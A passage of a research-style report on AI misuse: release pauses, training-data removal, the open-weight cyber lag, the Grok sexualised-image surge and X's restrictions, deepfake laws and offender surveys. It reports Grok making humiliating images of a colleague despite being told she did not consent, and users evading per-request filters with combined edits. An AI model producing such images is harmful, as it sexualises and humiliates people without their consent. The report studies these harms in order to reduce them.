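In November 2026, Anthropic decided to pause the general release of new frontier models, meaning the most capable ones, until its filters against misuse improve. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the decision in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes the aim as keeping safety and security measures in step with development.

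Withholding a model from everyone stops all legitimate use as well as all misuse, so in Anderljung and Hazell's terms its targetedness ratio is only 1. Withholding a model is worthwhile only if the misuse would do more harm than the legitimate use would do good.

A limited release offers a better balance of security benefit to misuse risk. In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected defenders access to Claude Mythos Preview, which could build complete cyberattacks by itself. Fasano and colleagues report that the defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. The company kept much of the model's value for security while denying the public access to the model.

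### Removing knowledge from the training data

Users can delete the filters on an open-weight model, so its developer has more reason to limit what the model learns. The Chinese company Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data. The released version solved 81% of the tasks in Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws, compared with 90.5% for a version trained with that material.

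The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3%. Without the cuts, the new version would have gained 57 percentage points. The cuts reduced that gain by between nine and ten points, or about a sixth, so the released model is still far better at hacking than its predecessor.

The cuts also reduced the capability available to offenders by less than they reduced the model's own. A rival open-weight model, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, scored 85.7% on the same test, and an offender choosing between the two could use it instead. Moonshot's decision therefore lowered the best score available to that offender from 90.5% to 85.7%, about half the drop in its own model's score.

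Data removal has worked better for hazardous biology. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), researchers filtered text on dual-use biology out of the training data for language models. The models did poorly on tests meant to stand in for knowledge of biological threats, and their general abilities did not suffer. They also resisted attempts to restore the knowledge through up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (words or parts of words), roughly as much text as 2,000 long books.

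The results probably differ partly because of the kind of knowledge involved. Much of the dangerous knowledge in biology consists of specialised facts, which a developer can leave out without making the model worse at everyday tasks. But hacking draws on the same programming skills that customers pay for. The timing also differed. According to the announcement on the Kimi website, K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of K3, so it probably kept whatever K3 had already learned about attacks.

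Data removal can hinder honest users, even though it doesn't refuse requests as a filter does. A vaccine researcher may find that the model provides little information about a pathogen. The developer could exempt a trusted researcher from a filter, but it can't restore removed knowledge for one person alone. Removal is therefore most suitable for narrow subjects that few honest people need to know about.

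### How long a capability stays out of reach

Safeguards on a closed model can keep a capability from offenders only until an open-weight model has it too, because offenders can then download that model instead.

Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the research group Epoch AI estimated this delay for cybersecurity at six to seven months in October 2026. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, scored 160 on Epoch's index of cybersecurity skill, between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). The best closed models had reached 171 by October. Some of these scores come from only a few tests.

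The estimate of six to seven months is measured back from October, but Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August. Offenders could therefore download a model slightly better at cybersecurity than GPT-5.4 only about five months after GPT-5.4 came out. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found a similar lag of four to seven months for two other open-weight models, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025.

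The gap in general ability is smaller. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) calculated that Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the best closed models on 3 December.

Some offenders must wait longer because the largest open-weight models need expensive servers. Epoch AI's list of findings, *Open-weight models*, includes a 2025 estimate that models small enough for a home computer's graphics card catch up with the frontier within a year. A criminal group that can rent servers may therefore have a capability months before a teenager with a gaming computer does. That advantage disappears if someone hosts the large model on a website the teenager can use.

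A high score also doesn't mean that an attack will succeed. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that, in a test by British and American evaluators, Kimi K3 completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in one of ten attempts. The network was deliberately vulnerable, and the evaluators had already given the model access to it. One success in ten is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from below 1% to about 45%, but an attacker who can run the model repeatedly needs to succeed only once.

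### Whether a few months' delay is worth having

The case for delay is that it gives defenders time to find and repair flaws before offenders have a model that can exploit them. If they succeed, the capability is less useful to offenders when it spreads. The vulnerabilities found with Mythos Preview are the best example. The delay can be temporary, as long as defenders stay a few months ahead with each new generation of models.

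How much a head start helps defenders depends on how quickly repairs reach users. If half of the computers that still have a certain flaw receive the fix every two months, 18% would remain exposed after a five-month head start and 35% after a three-month one. Shortening the head start by two months would therefore give offenders twice as many targets.

Published fixes can help attackers until users receive them. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, studied the time between a fix's publication and its arrival on users' computers. GLM-5.3 turned fixes for six releases of the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes, at a cost of about $1,000 per release. A head start in finding flaws is therefore worth much less if software companies distribute fixes slowly.

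Critics argue that withholding models no longer achieves enough to justify the drawbacks. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, agrees with the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries. He thinks the agencies have given up on keeping these models' capabilities from malicious users. On this view, organisations should prepare for attackers who have those capabilities. Restrictions can also hinder that preparation, since a small hospital is less likely than a large software company to be among the trusted defenders given access.

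Events in October 2026 fit either argument. After a wave of serious software vulnerabilities known as "Black October", Lambert (2026) reconsidered his earlier views on the danger of open-weight models in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* He noted that emergency responders were under strain but thought this looked like the system working. More reported vulnerabilities may mean that attackers have become more capable, or that defenders are finding years-old flaws.

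The case for delaying a model's release is stronger for software flaws, provided that defenders have access to the withheld model and can distribute repairs quickly. They can then prepare without giving attackers earlier access to it. The case is weaker for crimes that have no flaw to repair. For example, no update can stop students from misusing a photograph they already have of a classmate.

Holding back new frontier models can no longer delay AI help with some frauds, such as romance fraud, because fraudsters can already get that help from a smaller model. In the British study, the model that gave the most ready-to-use help was an altered version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, small enough to run on an ordinary laptop.

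## What happened when opportunities to misuse deployed AI changed

The largest change in what people could do with a deployed AI system involved Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, which also owns the social network X. In late December 2025, X made it much easier to alter other people's photographs with Grok, then restricted the feature twice within three weeks.

### A surge of 4.4 million images

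X users could reply to someone's photograph, tag Grok's public account and ask for a change, and Grok would post the altered picture in the same thread. A new feature put an "Edit Image" button on every picture. According to PetaPixel's *X Users Have the Power to Edit Any Image Without Permission* (2025), X didn't ask the original poster's permission or tell them about the edit.

In *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026) describe how a single reply on X replaced the four steps once needed to make and spread a fake nude: finding a tool, uploading a photograph, generating the picture in private and distributing it elsewhere. In terms of Cornish and Clarke's crime scripts, this removed most of the points at which the offender might have given up.

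Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) counted Grok's images for the New York Times in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*. Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before 31 December and more than 4.4 million in the nine days starting on that date, about 14 times as many. At least 41% of the later images, or 1.8 million, were probably sexualised images of women. Even if all the earlier images had been sexualised, the number of sexualised images would have risen almost sixfold.

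Other estimates of the sexualised share are higher. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026) examines a sample for the European non-profit AI Forensics. The Independent's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images* reports an estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate. *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok’s AI image generation* (Nolan, 2026) gives figures from the deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh.

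| Estimate by | Period | What it counted | Share of Grok's images |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times | 1–7 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% |
| AI Forensics | 25 December–1 January | People in minimal attire, such as underwear or a bikini | 53% |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 29 December–8 January | Sexualised images of men, women or children, including swimwear | 65% |
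| Genevieve Oh | 24 hours in early January | Sexualised content | 85% |

These figures rest on definitions too different to compare, and none is a count of offences. The Center did not look at the original photographs or the requests, so it could not tell who had consented or whether a picture had already shown a bikini. Some people, including Musk, used Grok to put themselves in bikinis. But most requests probably did not come from the person depicted. In Bouchaud's sample, 95% of the posts that tagged Grok were replies, and almost all of those were by someone other than the original poster.

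By Oh's count, Grok posted about 6,700 sexually suggestive or undressed images an hour, while five leading deepfake websites averaged 79. If that is the average per site, Grok posted about 17 times as many as all five together, so people moving from those sites can explain only a small part of the surge. The comparison omits undressing apps, which deliver images privately, and uses a broader category for Grok than for the other sites. Still, the gap is hard to reconcile with the view that opportunity only redirects people who would have offended anyway.

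### Musk's posts as a rival explanation

Musk promoted image editing on 25 December, and the Center dates the feature's launch to 29 December. On either date, the button was available before the surge, so its availability alone does not explain the timing. Conger and colleagues report that interest rose sharply on 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini and another of a rocket with a woman's undressed body on it.

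Those posts publicized the tool to a huge audience, suggested a request to copy, and presented the pictures as a joke that the platform's owner enjoyed, all of which could have increased misuse. In the earlier comparison with a landlord, Musk was like a manager showing visitors that he does not mind misuse. He did roughly the opposite of what Cornish and Clarke's catalogue recommends for managers, which is to set rules and discourage imitation.

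Users then encouraged one another. The Guardian reported on a sample of about 500 posts in which people coached each other on how to word requests. CIR's *Grok'd*, a rapid analysis of 1,625 requests from one hour on 7 January, found that more than half contained similar or repeated language. Copying a request takes less effort than inventing one, which fits the situational model. It also shows users that others are making the same request, which fits the social model.

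Nobody has the comparison needed to separate the two causes. X could have created one by giving the button to a random half of its users before Musk mentioned it. CIR points out that ChatGPT and Google's image generator Nano Banana have safeguards and have seen far less visible abuse. That is weak evidence that the safeguards work, because people mostly use those tools in private, where abuse would be less visible anyway.

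Users' upbringing, self-control and long-standing attitudes to women cannot have changed much in nine days. These traits may explain who joined the surge, but the increase itself must have come from something that changed quickly. The remaining explanations are the ease of the tool, the publicity and the apparent approval of other people.

### After the January restrictions

On 9 January, X limited Grok's image generation on its platform to paying subscribers. AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) reports that verified users produced 22% of the images before the change and virtually all of them afterwards. If those users kept producing images at the same rate and nobody subscribed to keep access, the number of images would have fallen by 78%. Conger and colleagues confirm a significant fall but give no percentage.

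A paywall applies equally to harmless image requests and to abusive ones, such as a request to undress a stranger. The British prime minister's spokesperson objected that X had turned the creation of unlawful images into "a premium service". Five days later X announced a narrower measure. *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* (Kapoor, 2026) reports that it would stop all users, including subscribers, from using the Grok account to edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. It would also block the generation of such images in places where they were illegal.

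AI Forensics found that people in minimal attire appeared in about half of Grok's images at the turn of the year and in fewer than 10% by 13–14 January. Combined with a 78% fall in the total number of images, that would mean at least 95% fewer such images on X. This estimate is rough because it assumes subscribers were as active as before. The decline began before X announced the second measure, so X may have added filters earlier without saying so, or the paywall may have deterred the people who made these pictures more than others.

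The filter had obvious gaps. Grok mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still drew women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. Matthews (2026) reports that journalists at The Verge could still use it to undress people in pictures on 15 January. The Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* describes a later Reuters test in which a reporter asked for humiliating pictures of a shy colleague, and Grok produced them even though the reporter said the colleague did not consent.

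The restrictions also did not cover Grok's own app and website. Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) noted that the app still generated pictures without a subscription, and CIR found that the website did not require a login. The website's image tool, Grok Imagine, could produce far more explicit material than the account on X. *Elon Musk's Grok still being used to generate explicit images* (Desmarais, 2026) reports that AI Forensics examined 2,000 conversations with Grok on 19 January and found that the overwhelming majority contained nudity or sexual activity. This shows that people were still making such images, but AI Forensics had no matching count from before the restrictions, so we can't tell how many had switched.

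None of these studies measured displacement. In the earlier formula for net reduction, the share of misuse that X blocked on its own platform (*b*) was probably high, but the share of blocked users who moved to the app or website (*d*) is unknown. The effectiveness of the substitute (*e*) depends on what the user wanted. The website was better than X for someone who wanted an explicit picture for himself, but worse for someone who wanted to humiliate a woman in front of her followers, because it did not post the result beneath her photograph.

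xAI could estimate the switching itself, since it runs both services. Outsiders had a smaller opportunity when Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok that month. A researcher could compare visits to undressing sites in those two countries with visits in their neighbours, before and after the block.

### What remained on X in February and March

Fontana and colleagues collected two million public conversations with Grok between 19 February and 27 March 2026 and could analyse 50,041 in which it had generated an image. An AI model flagged 2,643 of these as likely abuse, and a human reviewer confirmed 1,526, or 3.05% of the conversations analysed. Excluding 57 confirmed cases in which the user claimed to be the person in the picture lowers the figure to 2.94%.

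The 3% figure can't be compared directly with the 41% and 65% figures because Fontana and colleagues counted a case only if the user had explicitly asked for intimate imagery of a real person and Grok had supplied it. That is a much stricter criterion than counting pictures of people in bikinis. The researchers had no data from before the restrictions and decline to say whether misuse rose or fell. AI Forensics' figures are better evidence of a fall, though they cover only the first few days after the paywall.

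The later requests suggest how users adapted. Users asked for swimwear, which X had promised to block, in only 5% of the confirmed cases, while in 42% they asked Grok to remove clothes or expose more of the body. Others asked for transparent fabric, a costume or a different pose, and three-quarters of the cases combined at least two kinds of change. A filter that checks one request at a time may classify each edit as harmless. Nobody coded the December requests in the same way, so some of this variety may already have existed then.

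In April 2026, X introduced a new photo editor with Grok built in. Engadget's *X has a slightly more functional photo editor now* notes that the new editor is in the window where people write their own posts, whereas the earlier one was underneath other people's posts. This change is a simple situational measure that makes a victim's photograph slightly less convenient to use, without relying on a filter to classify requests correctly.

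### Account bans and repeat users

X said it would permanently suspend accounts that made illegal content with Grok, according to TechSpot. How much suspensions could reduce misuse depends on how many offenders repeat it. The 1,526 cases that Fontana and colleagues confirmed came from 839 users. Most appeared only once, but 170 repeat users accounted for 56% of the cases, and the nine most active for 20%.

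If X had detected every case and banned each account after its first, and nobody had returned, the bans would have prevented 687 of the 1,526 cases, or 45%. The other 839 were first offences, which bans cannot prevent. The true share of preventable cases could be higher, because a sample misses some of each user's requests.

Accurate detection would also be hard. The human reviewer rejected 42% of the conversations the AI model flagged, so a company that banned people based only on the model's flags would punish many who had not broken its rules. Human review avoids this but takes time, and a very active user can make dozens more pictures in the meantime.

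Banned users can also return. Of the 20 most prolific accounts in CIR's data, six had joined in 2025. Most were older, which suggests that heavy users had not usually created accounts for the purpose. CIR could at least roughly locate 16 of the 20, and these were spread over at least four continents, so no single police force could have dealt with them all.

Payment makes it harder for banned subscribers to return, because they need new billing details as well as a new name. CIR sees this as the paywall's one advantage. Henry Ajder, a deepfake expert whom Nolan interviewed, was less convinced, because people can give false information and use temporary payment methods. Ashley St. Clair, a commentator, said many of the accounts that attacked her were already verified. The paywall may therefore discourage casual users from returning but have little effect on those who have already decided to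 pay.

AI companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic also publish threat reports about people they have banned for fraud, hacking and other misuse. These reports can show what offenders try to do, but they are poor evidence of whether bans reduce crime. A company can sometimes recognise a returning user by a payment card or a familiar pattern of requests, but it can't see what a banned user does after moving to a competitor or an open-weight model.

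Companies also choose which cases to publish, and they have good reason to publicise offenders they caught early and little reason to describe those they missed or failed to keep out. They can legitimately withhold details of how they detect misuse, which would help people avoid detection. But they could safely publish how many accounts they banned, how long each had been active before the ban, and how many belonged to people they had banned before. When Fontana and colleagues asked X for data under a European law on researcher access, X refused.

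### The TAKE IT DOWN Act and the closure of MrDeepfakes

The restrictions on Grok applied to one company's system, while the TAKE IT DOWN Act, a 2025 US law, applies to people who share intimate images without consent, wherever they share them. The House of Representatives passed it on 28 April. A week later MrDeepfakes, one of the best-known websites for sexual deepfakes, closed after a service provider stopped working with it. Nobody has confirmed that the law caused the closure.

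Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, treated the vote and the closure as one event because they happened too close together to separate their effects. They examined three forums that host sexual deepfakes: the message board 4chan and two sites they call Website A and Website B to avoid advertising them. Posts on these forums should have fallen if the event discouraged people, and risen if it pushed people there from MrDeepfakes.

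To estimate what would have happened without the event, they used the synthetic control method, which builds an artificial comparison group. Here the comparison came from other pornographic categories on the same forum, whose users had less reason to care about a law on deepfakes. The method gives each category a weight, so that

**expected deepfake posts in a week** = *w*₁ × posts in category 1 + *w*₂ × posts in category 2 + …

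The weights cannot be negative and must add up to 1. A computer calculates them so that the mixture matches the number of deepfake posts before the event as closely as possible. If 60% of one category plus 40% of another had matched the deepfake section until April, the same mixture would estimate how many posts the section would have had in the following months without the event. The difference between the actual number of posts and this estimate is the apparent effect.

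Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro tested whether a difference was unusual by repeating the analysis for each comparison category as if the law had targeted it. They then ranked all the categories by how far each departed from its estimate after the event, relative to how far it had departed before.

| Forum and category | Posts a week, compared with the estimate | Rank | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Website A, fakes and deepfakes | +737 | 1st of 27 | 0.037 |
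| Website B, "AI-generated" | +103 | 1st of 51 | 0.020 |
| Website B, "Fakes" | +17 | 23rd of 43 | 0.535 |
| Website B, "Celebrities" | −65 | 8th of 48 | 0.167 |
| 4chan, adult requests | +3,294 | 1st of 10 | 0.100 |

Website A also gained about 111 newly active contributors a week. On 4chan, 86% of a sample of opening posts were requests for synthetic intimate imagery, often of a girlfriend, colleague or classmate. The 4chan result is statistically weaker than its size suggests, because with only ten categories to rank, even the most extreme result has a one in ten chance of occurring by chance alone. The two null results on Website B also matter, because "Fakes" is that site's most specific label for altered pictures of real people.

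Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the event shifted activity to other sites. But on Website A, the rise began in mid-March, about six weeks before the vote. They suggest that users may have anticipated the law or reacted to a British online safety deadline on 16 March. When they moved the start of the analysis to that date, the gap was similar, at 763 posts a week. This confirms that the subforum grew unusually fast, but the early start makes the closure of MrDeepfakes in May a less likely cause.

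A simpler explanation is that AI imagery was becoming more popular anyway. Image generators were improving quickly in 2025, so a deepfake section could have outgrown categories that do not depend on AI, such as amateur photographs, even without a new law. The results from Website B fit this explanation. Posts did not rise under "Fakes", but they did under the recently introduced "AI-generated" label, which can also cover invented people. A better comparison would have included AI pictures of fictional characters.

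The increase on Website A also looks too large to have come from MrDeepfakes alone. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro cite a count of 48,734 posts with media from 1,880 MrDeepfakes contributors over about seven years, or roughly 130 posts a week. Website A gained more than five times that many weekly posts. Former MrDeepfakes users could account for the increase only if contributors had become far more active or many people who had only watched began to post.

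The study is therefore fairly good evidence that the vote and the closure did not reduce activity on these forums over the next five months, but much weaker evidence that they increased it. Closing one prominent site did no more lasting damage to the wider trade than the booter takedowns did.

### Enforcement and what users expect of it

The Act does not cover much of the trade. According to *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (2026), it makes it a crime to distribute intimate images without consent, but not to create or possess them. It also requires platforms to act on valid removal requests within 48 hours and to make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces this removal duty, which began in May 2026. The forum data end in September 2025, so they cannot show whether the duty works.

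In this period, people knew about the new offence but had seen little sign of prosecutions. For *It Takes a Forum*, Medeiros, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) read 4chan discussions from June to November 2025. When one user asked whether the new law had led to any arrests, another said no and added that people still posted celebrity deepfakes every day. Deterrence research would predict that a penalty has little effect on people who do not expect to face it.

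Some experienced users did change their behaviour. They spoke of moving to private groups on Session, an encrypted messaging app, which one of them believed the law did not cover. This is displacement, but it may still do some good, because a picture in a private group reaches fewer people than one on a public board. However, the victim is also less likely to find out about the picture, and the police will find it harder to trace.

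In an earlier audit described by Fontana and colleagues, researchers reported intimate images to X either as non-consensual nudity or as breaches of copyright. Within three weeks, X had removed none of the images reported as non-consensual nudity, but it quickly removed those reported for breach of copyright. Repeating the audit would show whether the 48-hour removal duty has closed this gap. The number of prosecutions can't show this, because the criminal offence and the removal duty work separately.

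Companies that supply the tools can act without waiting for a court. In May 2025 Civitai, a large library of image models, removed models that imitate real people. Medeiros and colleagues saw a brief spike in talk of such tools on 4chan in July and August and suggest that the trade may have moved there. Their data begin in June, so they cannot compare the spike with the level of discussion before the ban. One user complained that people now had to make private models of celebrities, which suggests that some of the activity continued elsewhere. He also said he could not find models of two women he wanted, which suggests that the ban may have made some misuse harder.

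In October 2025, an undressing app reserved the right to cancel the credits it gave users for recruiting others. Mentions of the app on Reddit dropped sharply, and many of those that remained were complaints about lost credits. Some users switched to other apps. The change usefully reduced free advertising for one product, but nobody measured whether people made fewer pictures.

### Countries with explicit laws

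For *Who Gets Deepfaked?*, Shultz searched about two dozen deepfake sites for the names of roughly 2,200 members of parliament in eight democracies. In the preliminary results, women were far more likely to appear than men, and legislators in countries with explicit laws against sexual deepfakes were less likely to appear than those elsewhere. Shultz reads the difference between countries as a sign of mild deterrence.

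This is only an association. The sample has 2,200 people but only eight countries, so one or two unusual countries could produce the whole difference. Countries with such laws may also have less famous politicians, or languages that the big deepfake sites rarely serve. The comparison is even less reliable because only dozens of names turned up.

The direction of cause is also uncertain. A law might discourage people from making the pictures, or it might only help legislators have them taken down, and researchers cannot tell which from a search of websites. A law in the victim's country also might not apply to the person who made the picture, who may live anywhere. Stronger evidence would come from checking whether legislators became less likely to appear in such pictures after their countries changed their laws, while legislators in other countries did not.

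## Surveys and community studies of motives and norms in AI misuse

Anyone designing a social programme to change people's motives for misusing AI needs to know what those motives are and what offenders' friends think of the behaviour. Researchers have interviewed and surveyed people who make synthetic intimate imagery, and have read what they write to one another online. The results may not apply to fraudsters, who mostly want money.

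### Why people make and share the images

*Sexualized Deepfake Abuse* (Flynn, Powell and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with ten people in Australia who had made sexualized deepfakes, and with 15 victims. *AI-generated image-based sexual abuse* (Umbach, Henry and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 7,231 adults in Australia, Britain and the United States. The survey figures below come from *Perpetrators of AI sexual abuse often view their actions as a joke* (Hedrih, 2026).

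| Motive | Interviews | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Four victims described extortion; no offender gave money as a motive | 12% of makers and 20% of sharers |
| Sexual gratification | Not among the main motives | Second most common reason for viewing |
| Revenge | Offenders and victims described it after break-ups or rejection | 22% of makers and 26% of sharers wanted to destroy someone's reputation |
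| Curiosity | Only offenders mentioned it | Experimenting with the technology was one of the two main reasons for making images |
| Status and amusement | Offenders and victims described the approval of friends | Showing off was the other main reason for making images; fun was the main reason for sharing them |

Some of the differences depend on who agreed to talk. Extortionists are unlikely to volunteer for an interview. All ten of the Australian offenders had also shared images, so the interviews included no one who makes them only for private sexual use.

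*Perspectives on Non-consensual Deepfake Pornography* (Le and Döring, 2026) analyzed 134 Reddit posts about specific cases, 30 of them written by people who had made the images. One of these posters said he had given up ordinary pornography for AI images of his friends and felt addicted to them.

Only offenders cited curiosity as a motive, perhaps because it is more flattering than revenge. Flynn and colleagues found that it was seldom anyone's sole motive. Even so, several offenders were surprised by how easy the tools were, and one was excited to find that he could make such a thing at all. Some of them might never have started if the tools had been harder to use.

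Status took different forms. One man said his friends admired his skill in making the images and recalled that "No one said, 'don't send that'". Another made sexual pictures of male friends for stag parties and had some printed on T-shirts.

Jokes of this kind may explain why sharers in the survey more often reported images of men (56%) than of women (41%). Studies that count the tools find the opposite. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) examined more than 2,000 downloadable models for imitating particular people, and 96% of them targeted women. A survey counts each respondent once, so a man who made one joke picture has the same weight as a man who made hundreds of pictures of women.

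### How many people do it

In the three-country survey, 3.2% of adults said they had made, shared or threatened to share such images, with rates of 6.1% in Britain, 3.5% in Australia and 2.6% in the United States. With about 2,400 respondents per country, those rates imply roughly 290 offenders, so the percentages for motives are based on a fairly small group.

G. Lorca and Puente-Bienvenido (2026), in *AI altered explicit imagery abuse*, surveyed 1,210 people aged 16 to 29 in Spain and found much higher rates. 11.8% said they had used AI or similar technology to make fake sexual content of someone close to them, and 12.6% said they had shared such content. Making this content was more common among men (14%) than women (10%), and among people in their twenties than teenagers (6%).

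Online surveys can easily exaggerate rare behaviour. The Spanish question offered three answers, one of which was an admission, so if 6% of respondents had clicked at random, they would have added about two percentage points to the admission rate. Shame lowers that rate, because some offenders will not admit what they did even anonymously.

### Excuses and rules in the deepfake forums

Many offenders agree that the images can do harm but think their own case is different. In 1957 the sociologists Gresham Sykes and David Matza called such excuses "techniques of neutralization", which include denying that anyone was hurt and blaming the victim. One Australian belonged to an online group in which up to 20 people edited and passed around a woman's pictures from the subscription site OnlyFans. A couple of members objected, but the group decided that she was "fair game" because she had put the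 pictures online herself.

Timmerman, Mehta and colleagues (2023), in *Studying the Online Deepfake Community*, found similar excuses on a larger scale. They collected about 1,200 threads from r/deepfakes, the Reddit forum where the practice began, and more than 5,200 from the discussion pages of MrDeepfakes. The MrDeepfakes data ran from February 2018 to August 2021 and covered almost 4,000 accounts. Four researchers read 148 general discussion threads to identify common themes.

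Members of the forum argued that a video is not violence, that people had edited photographs this way for decades, and that they would be flattered to appear in a deepfake themselves. Some said they only supplied what others wanted. But a vocal group thought it wrong to make pornography of people without their consent, and everyone who discussed using deepfakes for fraud opposed it. The forum therefore had moral norms, although they didn't protect the women in its videos. Members opposed fraud partly because they feared it would bring stricter laws.

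The site's rules are harder to assess. One post describes an attempt to limit which deepfakes the site would host, but Timmerman and colleagues did not measure whether members complied. Members also advised one another to encrypt their files, use false names and add watermarks saying that a video was fake. The watermarks were meant mainly to protect the maker, and although they make a video less deceptive, the woman in it is still exposed.

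People also used the forum to learn skills. Requests for technical help and the replies to them made up 42% of its threads and 60% of its comments. Newcomers could find the forum through ordinary tutorials. Of 30 YouTube tutorials, 17 linked to two popular deepfake programs, whose pages linked to MrDeepfakes.

Beginners now need such a forum less. In one of the Reddit threads that Le and Döring studied, a commenter explained in a few lines how to digitally undress someone with a program from the App Store. Someone who follows those instructions may never join a community of makers, in which case its rules can't influence them.

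A lack of trust limited the deepfake trade more than a lack of skill did. Members expected any forum outside MrDeepfakes to be banned, and they distrusted journalists and researchers. When the researchers advertised paid interviews, more than 250 people saw the notice, but only one gave an interview. Buyers and sellers settled their terms in private messages. Forums for fraud or hacking may work differently, so these findings don't show how members of those forums regard AI.

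### What Reddit's ban did

Reddit closed r/deepfakes in February 2018, and MrDeepfakes opened eight days later. Timmerman and colleagues think the ban may have backfired, because people who wanted to learn the technique for lawful purposes then had only a pornography site to go to. They report that paid requests rose from about seven a month on Reddit to 70 in August 2021.

Their own figures support a more favourable view of the ban. From 2020, MrDeepfakes averaged about 725 posts a month, less than a tenth of the number on r/deepfakes in its busiest month. That month came just after heavy press coverage, so activity might have fallen without a ban. The figure for paid requests also comes from a single month. MrDeepfakes had 453 paid-request threads over the whole period, or about 11 a month.

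### Public disapproval and private tolerance

Desroches, Hull and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,700 people aged 16 and over in England and Wales for *Examining public attitudes to deepfakes*. While 92% agreed that sexual deepfakes are harmful, about a quarter accepted or felt neutral about making, viewing, sharing or selling them without consent. The people in this quarter were more likely to be men under 45, to watch pornography and to hold misogynistic views.

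The quarter includes people with no opinion, so it does not measure approval. Crest Advisory, which ran the survey, also told the regulator Ofcom that the results should not be generalised to the whole population.

Disapproval depends on the circumstances. In *'It's still abuse'*, Henry, Beard and Given (2026) asked 7,231 people in Australia, Britain and the United States to judge short descriptions of cases. Respondents thought it worse to target a partner than a celebrity, and worse to make an image to share than to keep for personal use. In a 2024 American survey by Brigham and colleagues, which Flynn and colleagues discuss, people were more tolerant of searching for and viewing the images than of making them.

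These distinctions help explain how forums can thrive despite public disapproval. MrDeepfakes mostly hosted deepfakes of celebrities, whom the public is less inclined to protect, and most of its audience only watched. In the three-country survey, 18% of adults had deliberately viewed sexual deepfakes, more than five times as many as had made or shared them. But celebrities are no longer the usual victims on every forum. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) found that 56% of the people targeted on 4chan were not celebrities.

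Forums also need very few members. If 3% of adults in a country of 50 million adults are willing to make such images, that is 1.5 million people, but MrDeepfakes' discussion pages had fewer than 4,000 accounts. A campaign that raised public disapproval from 92% to 95% might not reach any of those account holders.

People who disapprove often keep quiet. Most people who witness image-based abuse do not intervene, according to Mainwaring, Scott and Gabbert (2026) in *Situational facilitators and barriers of bystander intervention intent in image-based sexual abuse*. An offender may take their silence for approval.

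People's responses to a story can change with how it is told. Le and Döring examined the replies to two people who had made images. Many commenters comforted the one who described guilt and thoughts of suicide and encouraged him to improve himself, while many replying to the other, who described his excitement, asked which tool he used. The researchers chose these threads because they had many comments and covered their themes fully, so the threads illustrate possible reactions but don't show how common each one is.

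### School lessons and bystander programmes

It makes sense to teach young people about the law, because many do not know it. Only 14% of respondents to the English and Welsh survey were aware of current legislation on deepfakes. The need to teach about harm is less obvious, because most people already agree that the images are harmful. A lesson might do more by challenging excuses, such as the idea that a picture is harmless if it is a joke or if the maker keeps it to himself.

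Spanish respondents who had completed upper secondary school were about half as likely to report having made the images as those with only compulsory schooling (7% compared with 15%). This doesn't show that lessons prevent this behaviour, because people who stay at school differ in many other ways, and the rate rose again to 11% among those with higher education.

Setty and Hunt (2026), in *Beyond 'just say no'*, reviewed how England responds to image-based abuse among young people and called the response fragmented, punitive and often ineffective, but they did not run a trial. *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (2025) reports an experiment that measured whether people could recognise deepfakes. Being able to recognise deepfakes may not make students less willing to create them.

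Bystander programmes teach people to object or get help when they see abuse. Mainwaring and her co-authors measured what people said they intended to do, which may differ from what they would do in front of their friends. In 54 of the 134 cases in the Reddit posts, the bystander was the offender's current or former partner, and some had found the images by accident on a phone or shared computer. These partners could be the "intimate handlers" of routine activity theory, but the posts suggest that they often find out too late to prevent anything.

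### Honour codes and AI cheating

An honour code asks students to promise not to cheat and, at some universities, to report those who do. It could affect AI cheating if students believed their classmates took it seriously. Birks and Clare proposed a mild version, a signed declaration, but had not tested it.

A university could test the code by introducing it in randomly chosen courses and comparing the gap between supervised and unsupervised marks in courses with and without it. A survey would be a poor test, because students who have just signed a code may be less willing to admit breaking it. The university would also have to specify which uses of AI count as cheating, because students have no common norm to enforce if one lecturer encourages them to use a chatbot and another forbids it.

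### Rules of model-sharing sites

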